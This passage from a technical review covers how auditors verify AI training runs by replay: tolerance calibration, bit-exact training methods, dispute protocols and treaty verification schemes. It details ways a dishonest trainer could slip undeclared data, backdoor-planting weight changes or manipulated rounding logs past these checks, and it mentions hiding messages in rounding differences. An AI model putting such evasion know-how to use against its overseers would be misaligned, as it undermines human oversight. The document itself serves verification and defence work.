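Memorization also gives an estimate of how much data a trainer skipped. The verifier computes how much each example's memorization rose over the segment. Skipped examples should behave like held-out ones, and by definition 10% of held-out examples fall in the lowest tenth of held-out values. So if 4% of the segment's examples fall in that range, the trainer can have skipped at most about 40% of the segment. In tests that left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data, this estimate consistently distinguished complete segments from incomplete ones.

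Secretly added data are harder to find, because the verifier can't test examples it doesn't have. But adding 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% more from a different source, made the weights move noticeably further over the segment, which gives the verifier a reason to replay it.

The evidence for memorization comes from language models with at most 1 billion weights. The effect was stronger in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low. The seed rule doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the data don't exist before training starts.

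### What remains undetected

Choi and colleagues concede that a trainer could still get away with several kinds of undeclared change:

- adding a modest amount of data in a few segments, which could include copyrighted text or examples that plant a hidden behavior;
- making small direct changes to the weights, which could also plant a hidden behavior;
- disguising a large change with undeclared settings, such as a temporarily lower learning rate;
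- combining attacks so that each one hides the traces of another.

Replay can catch an undeclared learning rate if the verifier draws a segment that used it. Small additions of data and small changes to the weights are harder to catch, because they may stay within the tolerance even when the verifier replays the segment containing them. A limit on the running total restricts changes that a trainer repeats in many segments, but a single change adds very little to that total.

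An attacker who makes a single change has the most reason to make it in the final segment, since no later training can undo it. A verifier that checks 50 of 1,000 segments at random would miss that segment 95% of the time, so every audit should include it. Replaying it still won't reveal a change that fits within the tolerance. To catch such a change, the verifier needs a measure that leaves less room for targeted changes, such as the gradient profiles that stopped the targeted attacks in Su and colleagues' tests.

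## Exact replay and what it costs

If the verifier's replay reproduces every bit of the reported weights, the tolerance can be zero. The main argument for exact replay is that any nonzero tolerance, however carefully calibrated, leaves a dishonest trainer some room to cheat. Donaghy and colleagues point to research showing that a small number of training examples can plant a hidden behavior in a language model, so even a tight tolerance may be too loose.

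Exact replay also prevents the drift that can build up across segments when each is accepted within a tolerance. If every segment matches exactly, the final weights are the ones that the declared training produces. Different people can therefore check a few steps each and together cover the whole run. They only have to compare 32-byte hashes, so they don't need to choose a distance measure or calibrate a tolerance.

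Exact replay is difficult when two machines' hardware adds numbers in different orders. The trainer can record how it rounded so that the verifier can round the same way, or both can use software that fixes the same order of operations on every machine.

### Recording how numbers round

Srivastava and colleagues compute in a higher precision than the model needs and round often. For a model with fp32 weights, the trainer runs each layer in 64-bit precision (fp64) and rounds the output to fp32 before the next layer uses it. It rounds the gradients the same way during the backward pass. Differences between GPUs affect only the last digits of an fp64 number, so rounding usually removes them. Sometimes, however, the results from two GPUs fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary and round to different values. In their tests, models trained with rounding alone still diverged.

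The trainer therefore also logs which way it rounded. As a simplified example, suppose both parties round to two decimal places, so the boundary between 1.23 and 1.24 is 1.235.

1. The trainer's GPU computes 1.23499. The trainer rounds it to 1.23 and logs "down".
2. The verifier's GPU computes 1.23501, which would normally round to 1.24.
3. The verifier finds "down" in the log and rounds to 1.23 instead.

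Both continue with exactly 1.23, so the next layer starts from identical inputs.

Logging a direction for every value would cause new errors. Suppose the trainer's GPU computes 1.23001 and the verifier's computes 1.22999. Ordinary rounding takes both to 1.23, the trainer's value down and the verifier's up. If the trainer had logged "down", the verifier would round down to 1.22. The trainer therefore logs a direction only for values near a rounding boundary and writes "ignore" for the rest.

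A threshold, τ, defines "near". The trainer measures how far rounding moves each value, which is at most half the gap between neighboring numbers (0.005 in the example), and logs a direction if this distance exceeds τ. If the two GPUs differ by at most d, τ has to lie between d and 0.005 − d. With a lower τ, the trainer could log a direction for values like 1.23001, and with a higher one, it could miss a value that the GPUs round differently. In the example, d is 0.00002, so any τ between 0.00002 and 0.00498 works. A high τ within this range is better because long stretches of "ignore" compress well.

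Srivastava and colleagues find τ separately for each type of layer:

1. Run the layer on many random inputs on pairs of different GPU models.
2. Keep the outputs that the two GPUs round to different numbers.
3. Measure how far rounding moved each of these outputs on both GPUs.
4. Search for the highest τ that is still below all of these distances.

The result was 0.305 of the gap between neighboring fp32 numbers for a convolution, 0.465 for a linear layer, and 0.499 for normalization layers, where the GPUs barely differed. If values are spread evenly between neighboring numbers, the trainer logs a direction for about 39% of the convolution's outputs and 0.2% of a normalization layer's.

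This method therefore still needs calibration, and a GPU missing from the calibration could differ by more than the threshold allows. If τ is badly chosen, the two runs stop matching and the verifier may reject an honest trainer, whereas a badly chosen tolerance may also lead the verifier to accept a dishonest one.

The method gave exact matches between all pairs of three NVIDIA GPUs (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti). The tests covered 100 epochs of training ResNet-50 (23 million weights) and one epoch of fine-tuning GPT-2 (117 million). Random numbers needed a separate fix, because the same seed gave the same numbers on different GPU models only for arrays of up to 40,960 values. The table shows what one training step required.

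| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log with one byte per value | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log after packing and compression | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Time for the trainer | 28 s | 11 s |
| Time for the verifier | 31 s | 13.5 s |

The full ResNet-50 run has about 78,000 steps, so its logs would take up about 7.5 terabytes. The time without rounding or logging probably already includes the slower fp64 arithmetic. If it does, the total slowdown compared with ordinary training is larger than the table shows.

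Almost all of the log is unnecessary. For ResNet-50, the verifier had to correct only about 25 of roughly 456 million values per step, but nobody can yet predict which ones. When Srivastava and colleagues rounded more coarsely, dropping the last five binary digits of fp32, the GPUs' results matched without any corrections. Coarser rounding hardly affected the models' performance but made training slower.

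A dishonest trainer who knows the verifier's GPU could also manipulate the log by finding the values near a rounding boundary and choosing which way each one rounds. With n such values, the trainer can choose among 2ⁿ possible models. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a minor risk because the trainer must still use the declared data and settings. They also found that changing the GPU moved the final weights by a distance of 1.1, compared with 133 for changing the data order. But these are typical distances, so they are weak evidence of how far a trainer could move the weights by choosing the rounding on purpose. At 25 values per step, the trainer would have about 2 million such choices in the ResNet-50 run, although each changes one number by only about one part in 8 million.

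They also assume that the verifier copies a direction only when its own value is near a boundary. Their correction rule doesn't check this, so a trainer could write "down" next to ordinary values and shift many of them by one fp32 digit. The verifier should reject log entries that override a value far from any boundary, which requires a limit on how much values can differ between GPUs when the trainer is honest.

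### Fixing the order of operations

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids rounding logs by making all machines add numbers in the same order. Each number in the output of a matrix multiplication is a separate sum, so its software library, RepOps, can have a GPU work on many sums at once without affecting the result. Within each sum, RepOps adds the products one at a time, from first to last. It also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines.

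The library works only if every chip rounds individual operations according to the IEEE 754 standard. The 2025 version supported only fp32 and one GPU at a time. The table shows how much longer training took than with standard PyTorch.

| GPU | DistilBERT, 66 million weights | Llama, 1 billion weights | Llama, 8 billion weights (fine-tuning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T4 | 258% | 374% | not tested |
| A100 | 312% | 67% | 126% |

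Small models slow down more on the A100 because adding one product at a time leaves part of the GPU idle when there are few sums to compute. The slowdown is also larger than these figures for most large models, because the figures compare fp32 with fp32 and developers usually train in faster 16-bit formats.

Exact agreement makes disputes easy to settle. In Verde, a client gives the same job to at least two trainers and compares the hashes of their results. If the hashes differ, a referee, who can be the client, finds out who is wrong:

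1. Both trainers send hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints spread over the run, and the referee finds the first one that differs.
2. Both rerun the interval just before it and send hashes of 20 checkpoints within that interval. They repeat this until one training step remains. For a run of 8,000 steps, the intervals shrink from 400 steps to 20 and then to 1.
3. Both list every operation in that step, with hashes of its inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ.
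4. If the trainers agree on the operation and its inputs, the referee recomputes it. If they disagree on an input, the referee traces it back to the checkpoint or to an earlier operation that both accept.

The reruns repeat less than 6% of the training, and the referee uses about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The procedure identifies the correct result as long as one trainer is honest. TAO, the protocol of Yao and colleagues, narrows down a dispute in a similar way but needs calibrated limits for every operation, while Verde needs only hashes.

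The trainers can also store fewer checkpoints, because they can recreate a missing one exactly by rerunning the steps before it. Without exact replay, the recreated checkpoint would not match the hash that the trainer committed to. Verde's main disadvantage is that at least two parties have to do the whole training run. A verifier who uses RepOps to replay a random sample of segments avoids this, but checks only those segments.

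### How far exact training had come by late 2026

Some developers have made training repeatable on one kind of chip, and a few have produced the same results on different kinds of chip. Matching results across different kinds of chip is much harder, and the deterministic modes of most machine-learning frameworks address only repeatability on the same machine.

**One kind of chip.** *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the leading Chinese open-weight laboratory DeepSeek, describes kernels that are deterministic throughout pretraining, later training and text generation. Each token's result also doesn't depend on its position in the batch. DeepSeek wanted this mainly to find the causes of bugs and loss spikes, and the report calls the slowdown minimal.

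Other measurements show larger slowdowns, although most come from text generation. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites a loss of about 20% in matrix-multiplication speed for kernels whose order of addition doesn't change with the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a complete text-generation system with such kernels initially lost about 61.5% of its throughput, and further optimization reduced the loss to about 34%. The system's developers then extended the approach to reinforcement learning.

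Attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, is a common source of variation during training. *DASH* (2026) reports that ordinary attention kernels produced gradients that differed by about 10⁻⁴ between identical passes, while deterministic kernels produced bit-identical gradients. Earlier deterministic kernels took extra time or memory because they either read some of the data twice or stored partial results and added them up in a separate pass.

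A verifier with fewer GPUs than the trainer also needs results that don't depend on how many GPUs share a matrix multiplication. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* achieves this with kernels that combine partial sums in the same tree-shaped order for any number of GPUs. The kernels also make a text-generation program and a training program produce bit-identical results.

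**Different kinds of chip.** The most complete demonstration is OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights that Donaghy and colleagues trained on 400 billion tokens. The run took about 28 days on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Anyone can replay its steps on a consumer NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary CPU or an Apple chip and get the same bits. This required an expanded version of RepOps and several further changes:

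- Where chips treat a number differently, all of them follow the least capable one. For example, every chip replaces numbers extremely close to zero with zero, as Apple's GPUs do.
- The program calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position, so it doesn't matter how the work is divided.
- The order of the training data doesn't depend on the number of GPUs.
- The GPUs combine their gradients in a fixed order. A single device can process the 48 GPUs' shares one after another and reach the same sum.
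- When averaging gradients, the program multiplies by a precomputed reciprocal instead of dividing, because CPUs and GPUs can round a division differently.

The table compares the speed of exact training with that of an optimized PyTorch version of the same model.

| Version | Tokens per second, 8 GPUs | Tokens per second, 48 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, bfloat16 | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| Exact, bfloat16 | 23,600 | 129,100 |
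| Exact, mostly 8-bit integers | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| Exact, mostly 8-bit integers, with a hash at every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |

Donaghy and colleagues report that the 8-bit version without hashing was about five times slower than PyTorch on 48 GPUs. The actual run hashed its state at every step, which raised the slowdown to about 6.7 times. They expect to remove most of the hashing time by computing the hashes on the GPUs. The 8-bit arithmetic also raised the model's final loss by about 0.2 compared with a bfloat16 run using the same recipe. When both used the same number format, exact training was about 9 times slower than PyTorch on 48 GPUs and 12 times slower on 8. The gap narrowed with more GPUs partly because the cluster's slow network slowed PyTorch down.

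Engineering problems interrupted the run several times. After each restart, the team checked whether replay was exact by comparing the hashes of the repeated steps with the earlier ones.

Auditing all of OPEN-1B on a single H100 would take more than three years at the speed of the original run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check separate steps. Until the volunteers have covered the whole run, undeclared data could go unnoticed in an unchecked step, even though replay is exact. If one of the 80,957 steps used undeclared data, auditing 1,000 steps chosen at random would miss it 98.8% of the time.

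### Replaying on the trainer's own machine

Liu and Sharma avoid differences between chips by replaying steps on the hardware that is doing the training. In their system, Training Witnesses, a monitoring program runs alongside the trainer's software and keeps a signed record of every update. Each entry includes hashes of the training data, the optimizer state and a "sketch" of the weights. The program makes the sketch by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed matrix with fewer columns, which leaves a smaller set of numbers.

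The monitoring program may check each update after it is made, with a probability of 1% in the main tests. To check an update, it reruns the declared training step from the same starting point and compares the sketch of the weights, the complete optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with the trainer's result. An outside verifier checks the finished record without redoing any training.

If each altered update fails when the program checks it, a trainer who alters 100 updates escapes detection 37% of the time, and one who alters 460 escapes 1% of the time. The guarantee is weaker for changes designed not to affect the sketch. If the optimizer state also matches, the program detects such a change only when the one random weight it checks is among those altered. Liu and Sharma tried to find such changes in a model with 100 million weights by optimizing against the sketch, but the sketch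 revealed every change they reported.

The sketch still needs a small tolerance because it has to work for a verifier who recomputes it on other hardware. The tests therefore counted a change as detected only if the sketches differed by more than about one part in 100,000. The security proofs assume exact arithmetic, so they don't cover this tolerance.

Training Witnesses adds at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use for a model with 2 billion weights on two GPUs. In a small test, the training loss was identical with and without it. But the practical version assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with a disguised program running on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma had an AI agent spend eight hours trying to forge a record, and it failed, but they did not commission a professional security audit. A verifier who replays segments on separate hardware doesn't need to assume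 that the program is safe from tampering.

### Exact or tolerant replay

Making different kinds of chip produce identical results slows down the whole training run, whereas a tolerance lets the trainer use the fastest software available. Exact training in bfloat16 took about nine times as long on OPEN-1B's cluster, a slowdown that is probably unacceptable for large commercial runs. Auditing 5% of a run with OVIG adds about 14% to the computation, plus calibration. Su and colleagues report that OVIG adds 4.75 times less computation than deterministic replay and needs about 1,149 times less storage and data transfer.

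The storage gap depends on the method of exact replay. Rounding logs grow with every step, but a fixed order of operations needs no logs. A fixed order also allows segments of any length, because the two runs stay identical. The trainer could then keep very few checkpoints, although each replay would take longer.

Exact replay on one kind of chip is the best option when the verifier can get that chip. Suliman and colleagues found that deterministic replays on the same GPU model matched exactly, and DeepSeek's experience suggests the slowdown can be small even for a very large model. But the verifier then depends on the trainer's chip supplier and has to keep the same software versions available for as long as audits may be needed. The trainer also has to use deterministic kernels from the start, since nobody can make a finished run repeatable.

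Getting identical results on different kinds of chip removes the dependence on one manufacturer but can create a dependence on one software library. Gensyn's RepOps library is proprietary, so anyone auditing OPEN-1B has to trust the company. If the trainer and the verifier share a faulty library, they will get the same wrong result and their hashes will match. A verifier who uses independent software and a tolerance might notice the fault.

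Within a replayed segment, exact replay gives much stronger protection than any tolerance, but it doesn't detect harmful examples in the declared data, because both parties train on them. It can also reject honest work, because a single bit flipped by faulty hardware makes a segment fail. A search like Verde's can trace such a failure to one operation, which helps the verifier distinguish an isolated fault from a changed recipe.

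A verifier can also use a tolerance for routine audits on whatever hardware is available and exact replay for segments that fail. If the trainer blames the failure on an unusual chip, the verifier can repeat the segment on that kind of chip and require every bit to match.

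## Fixing the tolerance before training starts

Suppose a verifier's own honest replays diverge by at most 0.004, and a trainer's segment then diverges by 0.02. The segment fails with the safety factor of 3 that Su and colleagues use, which gives a tolerance of 0.012, but passes with the factor of 10 that Nguyen and colleagues use, which gives 0.04. A verifier who picks the factor after seeing the divergence can therefore choose whether the segment passes, and can cite a published precedent either way. Picking the distance measure afterward gives the verifier the same freedom. If five measures each flag 1% of honest runs, independently of one another, a verifier who can pick among them afterward can fail almost 5% of honest runs.

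Fixing the tolerance before training removes this freedom, but the parties then have to set a limit for chips, data and phases of training that nobody has measured. A dishonest trainer who sees the limit early also learns how far a run can deviate and still pass. The verifier could publish only a hash of the limit and reveal it after training, but an honest trainer would then have to accept the job without knowing whether the limit was fair. Anyone who knew the calibration method could estimate it anyway. It is safer to publish the limits and test them against a trainer who knows them, as Su and colleagues do.

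A compromise is to fix the method for setting the tolerance before training and calculate the number later. A rule such as "three times the largest difference in honest replays by this laboratory on these three chips" leaves little to dispute, even if the laboratory takes its measurements after training has begun.

### What existing protocols fix in advance

Jia and colleagues require a tolerance only before verification starts, which can be long after the trainer has finished.

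Nguyen and colleagues fix the training procedure first and set the tolerance later, from the verifier's own run. The scientist experiments freely, then posts a "blueprint" with the dataset, architecture, hyperparameters and procedure before either party trains under it. After a rejection the scientist may post a new blueprint, and a public ledger records every attempt and its verdict. The record matters because the protocol doesn't limit attempts. If a run with a tenth of its steps invented has a 35% chance of passing, a scientist who submits three such runs has a 73% chance of getting at least one accepted.

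In the protocol of Su and colleagues, the client publishes the task, the segment length, the list of weights to train and all 46 limits at the same time. A trainer can therefore test the limits on its own hardware before accepting the job.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal, which uses no tolerance. It describes a machine-readable specification of one complete training step, which lists every operation with its dimensions, the precision of the weights and running sums, the communication pattern between GPUs, the batch size, the seeds and every other source of randomness. The trainer publishes a hash of this specification, along with hashes of the dataset and starting weights, and keeps the contents private. The trainer can also commit to public limits, such as a maximum amount of computation,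 and must then prove at each checked step that the running totals are still below them.

The design requires bit-exact training, which was 1.6% to 8.2% slower for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. The design is still a plan, and when it was proposed, nobody had produced the necessary kind of proof for the gradient computation of a network with even a million weights. A private specification would also be awkward to combine with a tolerance, because an outside laboratory cannot calibrate the tolerance for a training procedure it cannot see.

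The plan's check before training would also work with a tolerance. In that check, the auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the trainer runs one step on them and proves that the step follows the specification. With a tolerance, the verifier could replay a short dry run instead, and would find a wrong library version or precision setting before the trainer had used it for months.

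### Contents of a tolerance specification

The parties need to agree on what testing laboratories call a decision rule. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), a guide from the United Kingdom's accreditation body, UKAS, defines this as the agreed process for deciding whether a measured value meets a specification, and explains why a simple acceptance limit is not a valid decision rule by itself. According to slides from Hong Kong's Innovation and Technology Commission, ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for such laboratories, requires the rule to be clearly defined and, unless the specification already contains it, agreed to by the customer.

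A single number such as 0.012 leaves most of the decision about replay tolerance open, and several of the remaining choices depend on one another. Longer segments usually need a looser tolerance, so a trainer who can choose the segment length can indirectly choose the tolerance. The verifier should set the length, as Fang, Jia and colleagues argue in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). Under a rule from Su and colleagues, the verifier decides the highest acceptable rate of false rejections and the largest acceptable effect of a targeted attack, then uses the longest segment that meets both limits.

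Similarly, a larger penalty allows fewer checks. In their model of a million-step fine-tuning run with 2,000-step segments, auditing 1% of the segments adds 3.1% to the computation but requires a deposit of about $2,436 to deter cheating. Auditing 10% adds 28.4% but lowers the required deposit to $256.

The conditions of the calibration run also need to be specified. Nguyen and colleagues gave verifiers less data than trainers but had both train for the same number of steps. When they matched the number of epochs instead, their separate test of gradient statistics rejected 8.9% of honest runs of the particle classifier, up from none.

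The specimen below uses invented numbers for a fine-tuning job of 200,000 steps.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | 23 percentiles each of the absolute and relative gradient differences, for 200,000 random weights |
| Comparison batch | the batch that follows the segment; batch 1 for the last segment |
| Optimizer state | the same two profiles for each of Adam's averages, with separate limits |
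| Segment length | 100 steps during warm-up (to step 2,000), then 500 |
| Precision | fp32 throughout, TF32 off |
| Software | one frozen copy of all programs and libraries, with its hash; autotuning off |
| Chips | H100 for the trainer; H100, A100 or L40S for the verifier |
| Calibration | an honest pilot run on an H100; five segments each from warm-up, the peak learning rate and the final learning rate, with replays on all three chips |
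| Safety factor | 3 |
| Cap | the limits must reject a segment that skips its last 5% of steps, and one that leaves out a tenth of each batch |
| Dry run | 100 steps by the trainer, with a replay by the verifier, before training starts |
| Checks | the last segment and 29 random others, drawn after the trainer has committed to every checkpoint |
| Failures | one repeat on the trainer's chip model; a second failure rejects the run; a missing checkpoint counts as a failure |

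The pilot run takes 7,000 steps and its replays take 16,500, for a total of about 12% of the job. The audit replays at most 15,000 steps, or 7.5% of the job.

The specimen's weakest entry is the calibration at the final learning rate. The pilot reaches that rate after a few thousand steps, when its weights are still far from what they would be after 200,000, so the limits for late training are partly a guess. Fifteen segments are also too few to estimate how often honest work fails the audit. Confirming that the audit rejects fewer than 1% of honest trainers would require about 9,000 honest segments with no failures.

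### Who calibrates

The trainer knows the hardware and software best and usually has the most chips, but gains from loose limits. If the limit is a multiple of the largest difference between honest runs, one noisy segment is enough to loosen it. A trainer could leave autotuning on, let operations run in a changing order, or include a segment with a loss spike. Each of these produces real numerical noise, so the measurements would be authentic even though the trainer meant to inflate the limits.

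A client wants to catch a trainer who cheats, but it can also gain from setting the limits too tight, because under the payment rule of Su and colleagues it withholds the fee if a single sampled segment fails. If the client calibrates on one GPU model, or only on late segments with little variation, an honest trainer on another chip may exceed the limits. Publishing the limits before training starts gives the trainer some protection, since it can refuse the job.

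In Nguyen and colleagues' scheme, the verifier calibrates the tolerance alone, and they leave dishonest verifiers to future work. A hostile verifier could run the reference model with deterministic settings, measure no error and arrive at the minimum tolerance of 0.0001. Honest replays of their image networks diverged by far more than that, so practically every honest trainer would fail. A verifier who favors the trainer could inflate the tolerance by training several reference runs and reporting the noisiest. Tolerances for these networks varied so widely even without manipulation that an outsider could hardly tell whether a value had been rigged.

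A neutral laboratory has no stake in the verdict, but if it depends on trainers for its income, it has a reason to set a loose tolerance. Su and colleagues allow for a neutral laboratory and expect the audit committee to check its calibration.

MLPerf Training, a benchmark that compares how fast computer systems train models, shows how a shared body can set limits from reference runs. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, a working group with members from across the industry writes the reference programs and the rules. Dell Technologies' *MLPerf training introduction* explains that a submission may not converge in fewer epochs than the reference allows. The chipmaker AMD reports that in version 5.1 entrants to one benchmark could tune the batch size, learning rate and warm-up, as long as the results still fitted the reference points. This check measures how quickly a model learns, so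 it is far coarser than a comparison of weights. But the companies that compete under the limits also help to write them, which makes it harder for any one company to skew them.

### Safeguards against a distorted calibration

The calibrator should publish all the checkpoints, settings, and replays from the calibration, including any replays it would prefer to discard, so that others can repeat a sample of them. Public randomness should select the segments, because otherwise the calibrator can search for noisy or quiet ones.

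A rule that threw out any calibration segment with a large influence on the limits would discard genuine early-training noise. Su and colleagues recomputed their limits with one segment left out at a time. With one-step segments, the absolute limits changed by at most about 10% at the percentiles they examined. With five segments of 400 steps, the limits changed by up to 38%, even though the calibration was honest. It is better to have a second laboratory replay the influential segment and keep it only if the large difference appears again.

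If three laboratories calibrate independently, the parties can use the median of their tolerances. If the results are 0.010, 0.012 and 0.09, the median is 0.012, and the third laboratory can't raise it above that however much noise it adds. Taking the highest value would let one laboratory loosen the limit, and taking the lowest would let one tighten it. The median works only if every laboratory tests every permitted chip. If only one laboratory has the noisiest chip, the median won't reflect that chip's noise, and honest trainers who use it will fail the check.

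A cap on the allowed noise protects the verifier even if everyone in the calibration colludes. For single operations, the cap could be the theoretical worst case, but that was at least 100 times the honest error in the language models that Yao and colleagues tested. A calibrator could therefore inflate the measurements more than thirtyfold before limits with a safety factor of 3 reached the cap. The specimen bases its cap on known faults instead. If the calibrated limits would pass a segment that is missing 5% of its steps, the parties have to shorten the segments or reduce the noise, whatever the measurements were.

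### Changes during the run

Long runs rarely end on exactly the setup they started with. The parties can prepare for this in one of three ways, depending on what changes.

**A formula** suits changes that the schedule already contains. For a tolerance on the distance between weights, it could be

tolerance = 0.005 · D + 0.00005

where D is the replayed segment displacement. If D falls from 2 to 0.02 as the learning rate drops, the tolerance falls from about 0.01 to 0.00015 without a new calibration. The second term covers the rounding of the stored weights and has to stay far below D, or a trainer could skip the segment and pass. No formula of this kind predicts the effect of a new chip or library.

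**A versioned table** handles those. The numbers here are again invented.

| Version | Valid from step | Trainer's chip | Matrix library | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | H100 | release A | 0.012 |
| 2 | 60,000 | H100 | release B | 0.012 |
| 3 | 140,000 | B200 | release B | 0.015 |

A row may not change once it is published, and it applies only to segments that start later. The trainer commits to a row with each checkpoint. Otherwise, a trainer whose H100 segment diverged by 0.014 could claim afterward that it ran on a B200. A trainer may still choose the noisiest permitted chip to get its looser limit, so the cap has to apply to every row.

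**Recalibration at declared points** accounts for things nobody can predict before training, such as how noisy the late phase will be. In the specimen, the parties could agree to recalibrate at steps 50,000, 100,000 and 150,000. At each point, the calibrator loads a recent checkpoint from the trainer's run, trains honestly from there on each permitted chip, and compares these results with one another, without using the trainer's own result for the segment. Because the trainer produced the starting checkpoint, the calibrator should pick it at random from several recent ones. New limits should apply only to later segments, and a second laboratory should have to confirm any large increase.

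A change to the learning rate outside the agreed schedule alters the training itself, so the trainer has to publish the new schedule before the first step that uses it. The verifier then replays with the new values. Widening the tolerance to absorb such a change would hide the kind of departure that replay is meant to detect.

Sometimes a cluster fails and the trainer has to move to an uncalibrated chip overnight. The trainer can close the segment early, save a checkpoint and continue at its own risk while the calibrator measures the new chip by the agreed method. The tolerance is then set after the training it applies to, but neither side has had a chance to choose it.

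## Tolerances set by a regulator or a treaty

A company can't choose another regulator, and a state that dislikes a treaty's tolerance can only accept it or leave the treaty, whereas a client and a trainer who can't agree on a tolerance can each find someone else to work with. Setting the tolerance badly also has larger consequences under a regulator or a treaty. If it is too tight, a regulator may halt a lawful training run, or one government may wrongly accuse another of cheating. If it is too loose, a trainer can break the rules and still pass the check.

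A government would need a tolerance if it restricted how companies train large models and wanted to check what they reported. Shavit's examples of possible restrictions include a cap on total computation and a ban on training data that contains code for cyberattacks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the checking into two tasks: confirming that the declared training is accurately described and permitted, and confirming that no undeclared training took place. Power meters can help with the second task, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that they can't confirm that the declared work ran, and leaves that to replay and related methods.

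### Shavit's scheme

In Shavit's proposal, a chip's built-in software copies the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory at random moments, sends each copy to the trainer's storage, and keeps a hash of it for inspectors. Random timing stops the trainer from swapping in other weights just before a copy. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.

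Inspectors can check a small sample of chips. If a company owns 100,000 H100 chips and each logs its weights about once every ten days, roughly 770 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. Shavit estimates that monitoring runs of that size worldwide would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, employed 280 inspectors in 2021.

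A hash says nothing about how the trainer produced the weights. For each one, the trainer must therefore supply a training record with the data in order, the settings and the checkpoints. To protect trade secrets, the verifier at first receives only hashes of this record. The replay takes place on a cluster of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage:

1. The verifier enters the hashes for a segment, and the trainer loads the data, settings and checkpoints themselves.
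2. The cluster confirms that they match the hashes.
3. It starts from the first checkpoint and runs the segment's k training steps.
4. It compares the result with the weights logged on the chip and accepts them if the distance is below a tolerance, ε.
5. It reports only "passed" or "failed". A failure leads to an investigation.

Shavit writes that the tolerance ε should be small and depend on the replay noise and k, but doesn't give a value, explain how to measure the noise, or say who should set the tolerance.

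The scheme also makes ε harder to set than in an ordinary audit. Each chip logs only its own part of the weights. If that part is a thousandth of the model and errors are spread evenly, its distance is about 1/32 of the whole model's, so a tolerance meant for the whole model would be about 32 times too loose. The chips log at random moments, which rarely coincide with a checkpoint. One replay may run for 40 steps and the next for 900, so the verifier needs a tolerance for every length.

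Shavit also leaves open how much a record's data or settings must differ from the real ones for the record to count as false. A government would have to decide this before setting ε. By the earlier conversion from gradient noise, it could allow a tolerance of 5% of gradient noise if it chose to ignore 1 secretly replaced example in 800. If it prohibited even one replaced example, it could not allow any tolerance.

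Shavit sees an advantage in keeping the verifier's tests secret, because trainers would have to commit to their records without knowing which tests will be run. The IAEA also keeps some of its detection methods secret. But a company that faces penalties for exceeding a limit has a strong claim to know the limit. A regulator could publish the tolerance and keep other tests secret, using the secret tests only to decide which segments to replay.

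### Later work on verifying agreements

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, from security features in chips to whistleblower programs. One of them includes both replay on trusted clusters and sensors that measure power use. To deal with replay noise, they propose either eliminating its sources or modeling it statistically so that the verifier can distinguish it from cheating. They don't consider this a major research problem and expect pilot programs to settle the remaining details.

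That is optimistic for training, because their step-by-step plan for eliminating noise covers only running a finished model. For training, they rely on experiments by Choi and colleagues in which hardware noise was small compared with the effects of cheating. Those experiments don't cover the full range of chips, number formats and model sizes that a treaty would have to handle.

They also describe an attack that would pass under any tolerance. A trainer could submit a program that appears to train a model but overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. The replay would run the same program and match perfectly. The verifier therefore has to examine the code too, for example by checking that it computes a gradient from the data and changes the weights only through a simple update rule.

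Finding hardware that both sides trust is harder for rival states than for companies. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier supply and guard the chips in the cluster, while the trainer controls everything that enters or leaves the room. The verifier might want to use the same chip model as the trainer to reduce noise, but those chips could contain hidden functions that falsify the result. They suggest, among other options, having the trainer convert the program to run on the verifier's own hardware and check that the results roughly agree. States that distrust each other's chips would therefore need a tolerance even if the trainer's own chips gave perfectly repeatable results.

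The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief, does not discuss replay or a tolerance. It supports the idea of neutral data centers that the parties build and guard together. It also considers confidential computing, a chip feature that lets two parties run agreed code without seeing each other's inputs, but warns that this probably wouldn't withstand every attack by a state. The most optimistic expert estimate was that special verification hardware could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic was that this is impossible.

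Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for treaties, including cryptographic proof of training, were the least mature. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes tapping a cluster's network to record its traffic. The recordings would give a verifier independent evidence to compare with a replay, but someone would still have to run the replay.

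*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) makes the strongest case against allowing any tolerance. Cankaya assumes a rival who cheats whenever detection is unlikely, and argues that this rival could hide messages or extra computation in unverified rounding differences. Statistical checks can limit this but not rule it out.

Cankaya ran language models on rented NVIDIA GPUs with ordinary software and no special settings for determinism. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when the chip model, software, number format and division of work stayed the same, even on different physical cards. The exceptions were models whose software used atomic additions. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates GPU arithmetic on a CPU. For one block of Qwen3-4B, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly.

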